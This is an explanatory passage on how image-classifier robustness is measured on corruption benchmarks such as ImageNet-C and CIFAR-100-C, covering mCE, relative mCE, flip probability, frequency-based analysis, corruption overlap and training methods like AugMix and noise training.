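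ResNet-50's fifteen corruption errors add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9%. The published mean corruption error (mCE) is 76.7%. Rounding explains the difference, since each of the fifteen errors can be off by up to half a point.

ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of the corrupted images on average, but its mCE is 76.7% because the mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's. The 61% comes from multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error on that corruption, then averaging the results. It is close to the 61.9% error that *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, lists for a standard ResNet-50 on a sample of the same benchmark. To avoid confusion, *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the mCE.

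### Relative mCE

A model can have a low mCE just because it is good at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, which counts only the rise above the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of this over the fifteen types. The clean error is subtracted at every severity, although Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets that would make this clear. Their JPEG figures confirm it. ResNet-50's error under JPEG compression is 77% of AlexNet's 60.7%, or about 46.7%, which is 22.8 points above its clean error of 23.9%. AlexNet's error rises by 17.2 points, from 43.5%. The ratio of the two increases is 133%, which matches the published 132%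 up to rounding. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 81%.

On JPEG images, then, ResNet-50 makes 23% fewer errors than AlexNet, but its error rises by about a third more.

Relative scores depend heavily on the corruptions that affected AlexNet least. AlexNet's error rises by 13 points under brightness and 48.8 under impulse noise, so one extra point of error counts almost four times as much under brightness.

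### When the two scores disagree

Suppose model A has 20% error on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, while model B has 30% and 52%. A makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but its error rises by 30 points, against 22 for B. With AlexNet's average figures on ImageNet-C (43.5% clean, 78.9% corrupted) as the reference, A has a lower corruption error than B (63% against 66%) but a higher relative corruption error (85% against 62%).

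A is the better choice for blurry photographs because it will label more of them correctly. The rise is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes a network less sensitive to corruption or just more accurate overall.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found this kind of disagreement among real networks. The table shows some of their results on ImageNet-C, in per cent:

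| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

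That conclusion depends on measuring the rise in error in percentage points. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, because it labelled only 56.5% of clean images correctly. On corrupted images it labelled 21.1% correctly, a loss of 63% of its correct answers. ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 49%, so by this measure it was the more robust network. A program that guesses at random among the 100 CIFAR classes has an error of about 99% with or without corruption, which gives it an almost perfect relative score. A relative mCE is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error.

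DenseNet-121, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, is an exception to the pattern. Its clean error is higher than ResNet-50's, so better overall accuracy can't explain why its mCE (73.4% against 76.7%) and relative mCE are both lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that corruption tests may be a better measure than clean error of progress in what networks learn.

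An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard has a similar split on CIFAR-100-C. Two of its four networks had AugMix training, and the other two had adversarial training. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29, AugMix | 78.90 | 65.14 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
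| WideResNet-40-2, AugMix | 76.28 | 64.11 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial, extra images | 69.15 | 56.00 | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial | 60.86 | 49.46 | 11.4 | 18.7 |

A different network is the most robust under each of three reasonable measures. The network with the highest accuracy on corrupted images also loses the most percentage points of accuracy, while the network with the lowest accuracy on them loses the fewest. The smaller AugMix network loses the smallest share of its correct answers.

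### Reporting habits on CIFAR-100-C

Hendrycks and colleagues score models on the CIFAR sets by their average error over fifteen corruption types and five severities. RobustBench uses the same average, expressed as accuracy. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues also divide a model's errors by AlexNet's, but researchers usually skip this step on CIFAR-100-C.

Papers on test-time adaptation often use only severity 5. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) and *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) both do.

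A network's score depends on which severities are included. RobustBench lists an error of 34.9% for the AugMix-trained ResNeXt-29, averaged over all 75 conditions. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* reports 46.4%, or 11.5 points more, for the same network at severity 5 before any adaptation. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) gives the same figure. Together, the two averages imply an error of about 32% over severities 1 to 4.

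Comparing an average over all severities with an error at severity 5 leads to wrong conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average error of 53.4% over all severities for the same type of network with standard training. AugMix lowers this average by 18.5 points, to 34.9%, but comparing the 53.4% with AugMix's 46.4% at severity 5 would suggest a gain of only 7 points. The same mistake can hide the benefit of adaptation. The method in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* lowers the severity 5 error from 46.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement would look small if the 32.5% were compared with the 34.9% average.

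CIFAR-10-C has a third convention. In one experiment, *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* raised the severity of each corruption step by step from 1 to 5 and then lowered it again, so the test included severity 5 half as often as the other levels. An unadapted WideResNet had an error of 24.8% on this sequence and 43.5% at severity 5 alone. RobustBench gives 26.5% over all 75 conditions for what appears to be the same network. If severities 1 to 4 are counted twice and severity 5 once, the 26.5% and 43.5% figures imply an error of 24.7% on the sequence, close to the reported 24.8%.

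Papers also average over different numbers of corruption types. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) averages CIFAR-10-C results over nineteen types, including the four meant for tuning, so its figures aren't comparable with averages over fifteen.

That paper's method improves average accuracy by 0.57 points over the next best. Confirming a difference this small takes repeated training runs, because networks trained the same way from different random starting points score differently. In *NoisyMix* (2022), five AugMix-trained copies of ResNet-18 ranged from 64.4% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 88.1% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10-C. The test adds almost no randomness because its images are fixed.

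### What an average hides

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10-C. It correctly labelled 93.7% of clean images and 91.9% of images with altered brightness, but only 41.6% of images with Gaussian noise. These figures are dated, and AugMix networks had already reached an average accuracy of about 89% on the same benchmark. But better training still leaves large differences between corruption types. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, the AugMix ResNeXt-29 has errors near 30% on four corruption types, but 68.0% on shot noise, 73.0% on Gaussian noise and 74.7% on pixelation. Its average error of 46.4% is far from its error on any of these seven types.

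The average error can also fall while the error on one corruption rises. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* tested a simple adjustment in which the network rescales its internal signals to suit the incoming images. The average error fell from 46.4% to 35.4%, mostly because of large gains on contrast, pixelation and other types of noise, but the error under impulse noise rose from 39.4% to 42.7%.

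Robustness also varies by class. Benz and colleagues found that cats were the weakest class under adversarial attack, but dogs were the weakest under most of the corruptions they tried. Under Gaussian noise, the network labelled many images of other classes "frog" (class 7 in their numbering). This bias gave it very high accuracy on real frogs, even though it was not good at distinguishing them from other classes.

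Results are harder to break down by class on CIFAR-100-C, which has only 100 photographs per class. If a model classifies half of them correctly under one corruption at one severity, that accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Pooling the 75 versions of each photograph reduces the error less than adding the same number of new photographs would, because the versions all show the same object. The average also weights all mistakes equally, so labeling a boy as a girl counts the same as labeling him as a streetcar. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-56 mostly confused CIFAR-100 classes within the same broad group, such as people.

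Corruption accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, the probability that a classifier attaches to its answer. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* compared five ways of setting the confidence of an adapted ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C. The network's accuracy was 52.7%, but its calibration error ranged from 7.4% to 50.0% depending on the method. In the 50.0% case, at least some of the confidence scores must have been too low, because even 100% confidence in every answer would leave a gap of only 47.3 points. A user who sends low-confidence pictures to a person for checking would get very different results from the best and worst methods, despite their equal accuracy.

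### Flip probability

None of the scores so far shows whether a model changes its answer when the image changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this on a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, made of short sequences of more than 30 frames. In most of them the picture changes slightly from one frame to the next, for example by getting a little brighter or sliding one pixel to the side. The CIFAR sets have similar companions. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes:

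$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,t)\text{ with }\hat{y}_{i,t}\neq\hat{y}_{i,t-1}}{m\,(n-1)},\qquad 2\le t\le n$$

Here $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ is the class that the model predicts for frame $t$ of sequence $i$. The numerator counts the steps from one frame to the next where the prediction changes, and the denominator counts all the steps. In noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise and the frames have no natural order, so the formula compares each later frame with the clean first frame instead.

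Flip probability is calculated without the correct label. On five frames of a seal that gradually get brighter, a model that answers "seal, seal, otter, seal, seal" is right 80% of the time but changes its answer at two of the four steps, so its flip probability is 50%. A model that answers "otter" all five times gets the best possible score, a flip probability of zero, even though every answer is wrong.

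When the pictures gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's prediction flipped at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times in thirty steps. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over ten kinds of change. Ranking models by mean flip rate can also give a different order from ranking them by mCE. VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mCE (88.9% against 84.7%).

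On CIFAR-100-C, the natural counterpart is prediction stability. Accuracy limits it but doesn't determine it. If $a$ is the accuracy on clean images and $b$ the accuracy on corrupted ones, then:

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{prediction stability}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

Model A classifies 80% of clean images and 50% of corrupted images correctly, so its stability, the share of predictions that corruption leaves unchanged, can be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is 70% if 50 of every 100 images keep a correct answer and the 20 that were wrong from the start keep the same wrong label. It is 30% if only 30 images keep their correct answer and every other prediction changes. Studying explanations only where the prediction stayed the same therefore requires the model's predictions for each image.

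## Do the fifteen corruptions measure fifteen different things?

Several of the fifteen corruptions measure overlapping abilities. A network that does well on Gaussian noise usually does well on shot noise too, but may do poorly on fog. An average over all fifteen therefore gives some abilities more weight than others. Much of the overlap depends on whether a corruption changes the coarse or the fine patterns in an image.

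### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image can be written as a sum of striped wave patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times its stripes repeat across the picture. In a CIFAR image, it ranges from 0 (a uniform tone) to 16 (alternating light and dark pixels). Low frequencies make up coarse shapes, such as a dark streetcar against the sky, while high frequencies make up sharp edges and fine texture, such as fur.

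A row of pixels with the values 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and so on is the sum of a constant 0.6, which has frequency zero, and an alternating −0.1, +0.1, which has the highest possible frequency. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives 0.6 everywhere, so this blur removes the high frequency completely and leaves the constant unchanged.

The Fourier transform is a calculation that finds the strength of every wave pattern in an image. In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. To classify a corruption, researchers apply the same calculation to the change it makes, meaning the corrupted image minus the clean one:

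- Gaussian noise adds about the same amount at every frequency. It barely matters next to a photograph's strong low frequencies, but it can drown the weak high ones.
- Blur weakens the high frequencies, so most of the change is there.
- Fog adds a smooth cloud, which consists mainly of low frequencies.
- Lowering the contrast subtracts a faded copy of the photograph from itself. The change has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, so it is mostly low-frequency.

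Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, put a number on this:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\|H(\tilde{x}-x)\|^2}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted one, $H$ is a filter that removes coarse patterns, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared pixel values. For CIFAR images, the filter keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, so noise spread evenly over all frequencies has a share of about 71%. Fog and contrast have lower shares.

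### Training that helps with noise and hurts with fog

A classifier can use both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It was still about 50% with only high frequencies, which made the pictures almost invisible to people. They suspected that a network's training affects which frequencies it relies on, and therefore which corruptions lower its accuracy.

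To test this, they made a map of each network's sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time:

$$\tilde{x}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

$U_{i,j}$ is the wave pattern with vertical frequency $i$ and horizontal frequency $j$, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. They added the pattern to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, separately in each colour channel, and recorded the network's error. Repeating this for every frequency gives a square map of the errors, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. They used $v=4$, which changes a pixel value by about 0.125 on average (4 divided by 32), slightly more than Gaussian noise at severity 5 in the CIFAR files.

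Yin and colleagues compared a network with standard training to one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and another trained on adversarially attacked images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. On images with added noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

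The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment is a training method that alters images in various ways. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
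| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of fifteen types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under shot noise by 25 points and lowered it under contrast by 25. The average still rose by 5.6 points. (Yin and colleagues' fifteen types include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so this network did not meet its exact training corruption in the test.)

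These results are from 2019, and even then the loss on fog and contrast was avoidable, because AutoAugment improved on standard training for every corruption type except pixelation.

### Where frequency is not enough

Frequency doesn't fully explain how robustness to one corruption carries over to another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random patterns with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but worse on real fog, where its accuracy at severity 5 was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after standard training. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies.

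There are exceptions among the high-frequency corruptions too. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested a training penalty that pushes a network towards low-frequency information. On CIFAR-10-C, the penalty helped particularly against blur, as one would expect, and slightly lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. But it also lowered accuracy under impulse noise, which is usually classed as high-frequency, from 53.4% to 45.9%.

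How much a corruption lowers accuracy also depends on the training images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that fog cut accuracy by up to 70% on tasks where the classes differ mainly in texture, but did little harm on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the texture tasks had learned to rely on low-frequency cues that happened to correlate with the classes, and removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%.

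Frequency therefore gives a good first guess about which corruptions go together, but only testing can confirm that guess. Frequency also helps explain newer results, such as the finding in *FastDINOv2* (2025) that introducing fine detail late in training made networks more robust to brightness, contrast, fog and frost.

### The overlapping score

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured the overlap between corruptions by testing whether training a network on one also protects it against another. Their measure does not use frequency.

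For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, one trains three copies of the same network. The standard copy $s$ sees only clean images. In the training of $m_1$, half of the images have corruption $c_1$, and in the training of $m_2$, half have $c_2$. One then tests all three copies on clean images and on both corruptions. The robustness of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ is its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, written $R^{m}_{c}$. The overlapping score is:

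$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the robustness gained by training on the other corruption with the robustness gained by training on the corruption itself. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.60 to shot noise. Training on shot noise raises it to 0.90, and training on Gaussian noise raises it to 0.88. Training on Gaussian noise therefore gives 0.28 of the 0.30 gain, or 93%. If training on shot noise gives 90% of the corresponding gain for Gaussian noise, the overlapping score is about 0.92. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other, and 0 means that on balance neither helps with the other.

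Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap scores for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. The corruptions in a larger group that damages texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly. Two quite different network designs gave very similar scores.

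The groups don't match the benchmark's official categories. Fog is classed as weather and contrast as digital, but in Yin and colleagues' experiments, results on the two rise and fall together. Pixelation is also classed as digital, but it behaves more like a blur. Averaging within each official category first would therefore not remove the imbalance.

The overlapping score measures how far the benefit of training carries over from one corruption to another, which isn't quite the same as a correlation across existing models. In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured that correlation directly. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlapping scores, then measured how much accuracy 21 networks with a wide range of designs and training methods lost under each corruption. The average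 correlation between these losses was 0.67 for two corruptions from the same group and 0.10 for two from different groups.

Yin and colleagues' results contain similar evidence for CIFAR-10-C. In one experiment, they trained networks on every corruption they could apply except one, then tested them on the one left out. For shot noise, this closed over 90% of the gap between the standard network's accuracy on corrupted images and the new networks' accuracy on clean images. The training set still contained speckle and impulse noise, which are similar to shot noise. The same procedure closed about 60% of the gap for contrast and only about 10% for fog.

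### Why overlap changes the average

Suppose a benchmark has four corruptions: three noises, which all test nearly the same ability, and fog. Two models have these accuracies:

| Model | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Plain average | Noises counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 71.3% | 67.5% |

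Model B is 15 points better than model A on each of the three noise corruptions and 30 points worse on fog. B has the better plain average because its advantage on noise counts three times. If the three noise corruptions counted as one ability, A would have the better average.

The three noise types together make up 20% of the full benchmark's average, while fog makes up less than 7%. This weighting can have a large effect on results. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, noise training raised the average by 5.6 points, and 5.0 of those points came from the three noise types. If those three had counted as one, the gain would have been 2.7 points.

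Laugros and colleagues argue that this imbalance has shaped the field, because researchers develop their methods against ImageNet-C. They divided the fifteen corruptions into the eight that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. Then they compared four robust networks with a standard ResNet-50, using the corruption error relative to AlexNet:

| Training method | Gain on the eight overlapping types (points) | Gain on the other seven (points) |
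|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | 10 | 5 |
| AugMix | 15 | 8 |
| Adversarially chosen noise | 21 | 5 |
| DeepAugment | 22 | 10 |

All four improved more on the overlapping types, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The standard network was worse on those eight types to begin with (81% against 73%), so there was more room to improve, and one of the methods trains on noise directly. Damage to texture may also be easier to fix.

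Noise gets extra weight here only because the list includes several kinds of it, though that weighting may suit a user whose camera works mostly in the dark. *MNIST-C* (2019), a similar benchmark of handwritten digits, tried to avoid this problem. It started with 31 corruptions and kept fifteen, partly by dropping those that lowered accuracy in the same way as others.

### Do models rank the same on every type?

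Overlap also shows up in rankings. Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models, pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Yin and colleagues published full results for six networks: the four in the table above and two that filter out high or low frequencies before classifying. Six networks make 15 pairs. The rankings under shot and speckle noise are identical, so $\tau=1$. Under fog and contrast, 14 pairs are in the same order, so $\tau=0.87$. Under shot noise and fog, only 4 pairs are in the same order and 11 are reversed, so $\tau=-0.47$. Networks that did better under one of these two tended to do worse under the other.

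The six networks also differed much more under some corruptions than under others. Their accuracies ranged from 36% to 86% under impulse noise and from 57% to 95% under contrast, but only from 87% to 96% under brightness. A corruption that all models handle about equally well has little effect on their ranking by average accuracy, even though the average weights every corruption equally.

Six networks are very few, and their training was chosen to make them differ. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small networks that covers every way of filling six connections with five operations. This gives 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are truly different, all trained the same way, with flips and crops as the only image changes. They tested each of these 6,466 on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and published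 the accuracies, confidences and confusion matrices, which show which classes a network mixes up. For CIFAR-100-C alone, this makes about 485,000 accuracies.

On CIFAR-10-C, the gap between the average network and the best one grew with severity for most corruption types, so network design matters more as the images get worse. At severity 3, the rankings of network designs under different corruptions were "mostly uncorrelated", so a design that does well under one corruption may be mediocre under another, even with the same training.

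Average corruption accuracy was easier to predict than accuracy under individual corruptions. A search using only clean accuracy found designs that averaged 56.9% under corruption, close to the collection's best of 58.6%. Someone who needs a good average can therefore get close by picking a network with high clean accuracy, but testing on a particular corruption is a safer way to find a network that handles it well.

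A 2026 study gives a different picture. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tried to predict how well a model will do on altered images without using any altered images. Their score compares a model's outputs for pairs of clean pictures:

$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference for two images of the same class}}{\text{average squared difference for two images of different classes}}$$

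A model scores close to 1 if it gives nearly the same output for any two seals but very different outputs for a seal and a streetcar. Mahbub and Biswas ranked 27 ImageNet models by this score and by accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption. They compared the score ranking with each accuracy ranking using Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. The agreement was weakest for contrast (0.756), followed by glass blur (0.813), pixelation (0.837) and fog (0.838). It was 0.891 or 0.892 for the three noise corruptions and strongest for brightness (0.929).

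All fifteen values are high, which limits how much the rankings can differ from each other. If two rankings have correlations $a$ and $b$ with a third, their correlation with each other is at least $ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. This lower bound is 0.59 for any two of the noises, and 0.23 even for contrast and glass blur, which agreed least with the STAMP score. Every pair of corruption types must therefore have been positively correlated across these 27 models.

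The three studies make different comparisons, which may partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations in the other two. Mahbub and Biswas's models include old and new designs of very different quality, and a much better model tends to be better at everything. Laugros and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, which removes much of that general advantage. The networks in NAS-Bench-201 differ only in design. It isn't clear why their rankings are so weakly related, since some designs are also much more accurate than others.

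The fifteen corruptions don't measure a fixed number of abilities. In most comparisons, the noise corruptions are almost a single test, and results on fog and contrast often correlate. How distinct the groups are depends on which models are compared and whether the comparison uses accuracy or the drop in accuracy.

### Reading a per-type profile

A per-type profile lists a model's accuracy under each corruption and shows which corruptions account for a gain, but the fifteen accuracies are not independent evidence. A method that improves accuracy on all three noise corruptions may have improved only one ability, while one that improves it on shot noise, fog and elastic distortion has probably done something more general. A sharp drop on fog alone deserves more attention than its one-fifteenth weight in the average suggests, because few other corruptions in the benchmark would reveal the same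 weakness.

A recent result on CIFAR-100-C shows the practical difference. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, trained networks mostly on clean images, with regular rounds of noisy ones in between. They reported the average error twice, over all fifteen types and without the three noises. Two of their networks shared the same basic training method and differed only in the kind of noise:

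| Noise used in training | Clean error (%) | Error, all fifteen types (%) | Error, without the noises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24.8 | 46.3 | 43.7 |
| Impulse | 24.7 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The network trained with Gaussian noise has the better overall score only because of its results under noise, where the two averages imply an error of about 57%, against 71% for the other network. Those results are also the least informative about new corruptions, because each network had trained on one of the noise types in the test. On the other twelve types, the network trained with impulse noise was better by 1.3 points. It is the better choice for pictures that are blurred, foggy or compressed but not especially noisy, unless the profile shows a weakness on the type that matters most.

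## Does a higher score mean robustness to other image changes?

A network can improve on all fifteen corruptions and still fail on an image change outside the benchmark. How far an improvement carries over to other changes depends partly on the method behind it. Researchers have raised scores mainly by training on mixtures of altered images, training on noise, and adjusting a trained network to the corrupted test images.

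### Mixing altered images

AugMix is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. It treats each image as follows:

1. Pick one to three operations at random from a list of nine, such as rotation, a sideways shift or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). Apply them one after another, each at a random strength.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
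3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second, different mixture.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 in the original image and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 in the three altered copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies average 0.39. If the blend takes 40% from the original and 60% from this average, the pixel ends up at about 0.47. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps the mixture close enough to the original for the label to fit.

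AugMix also adds a consistency term to the loss, the number that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The network's class probabilities for the original image and the two mixtures are $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $M$ is their average. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency term.

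Suppose the network gives "seal" 80% for the original and one mixture but 20% for the other mixture, with the rest on "otter". The consistency term is then about 0.17 times $\lambda$. It would be zero if the network gave "seal" 80% all three times, but also if it confidently answered "otter" all three times, because the term doesn't use the label. Only the first part of the loss pushes the network towards the right answer.

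Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with several other kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-100-C. Mixup blends two different training images and their labels, and AutoAugment applies operations that an automatic search selected. The table gives the average error over all 75 conditions, in per cent:

| Network | Standard | Mixup | AutoAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 56.4 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 42.7 |
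| DenseNet | 59.3 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| WideResNet | 53.3 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 35.9 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 34.9 |

They also removed parts of AugMix to see what each contributed. On the WideResNet, random chains of operations alone cut the error from 53.3% to 43.6%. Adding mixing lowered it to 39.8%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 35.9%. More than half of the gain therefore came from the variety of the altered images.

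The method relies on the assumption that a network whose answers stay the same under many random, harmless changes will also handle changes it has not seen in training. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the operations that obviously overlap with the test, but the boundary is hard to draw. For example, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that posterising looks a lot like heavy JPEG compression.

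### Training on noise

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tried several noise strengths, and a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the noise at severity 5 of ImageNet-C (0.38). Since they compared the strengths on ImageNet-C, the score is probably a little too high.

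Noise training raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy (76.1% before, 75.9% after). The test contains Gaussian noise, so Rusak and colleagues also reported the average without the three noise corruptions, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The gain on the other corruptions was therefore 4.8 points, about half the 10.2-point gain on the full test.

The next table gives their accuracies for some of the corruption types, averaged over the five severities:

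| Test images | Standard (%) | Gaussian noise training (%) | AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 41 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |
| All fifteen types | 39.2 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| Without the noises | 42.3 | 47.1 | 50.4 |

Noise training helped most with corruptions that damage fine detail and did not help with fog or contrast, as the frequency account would predict. AugMix helped with contrast and especially with motion blur. Noise training has the better overall average, but AugMix is 3.3 points ahead when the noise corruptions are excluded.

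Accuracy on fog and contrast fell much less in Rusak and colleagues' experiments than in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where training on noise lowered it by 18 and 25 points. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and started from an already trained network, and either choice may have limited the loss.

Training on noise that matches the test can raise a model's score without making it more robust to other image changes. When Rusak and colleagues drew the strength of the training noise at random from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, accuracy under Gaussian noise reached 67%, nine points higher than with a single strength of 0.5. Average accuracy on the corruptions other than noise was 45.2%, about two points lower than with the single strength.

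They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second small network, which they trained in alternation with the classifier to produce whatever noise confused it most. This adversarial noise training reached 51.1%, or 47.7% with the noise corruptions excluded, so plain Gaussian noise of the right strength had already provided most of the benefit.

### Adjusting the network to the test images

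Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics needs no new training. Each channel in a network responds to some pattern in the image, such as an edge in a certain direction. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel's responses to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. After training, the layer normally keeps using the average and spread recorded on clean training images. Corruption changes both, so the recorded values no longer match the channel's responses.

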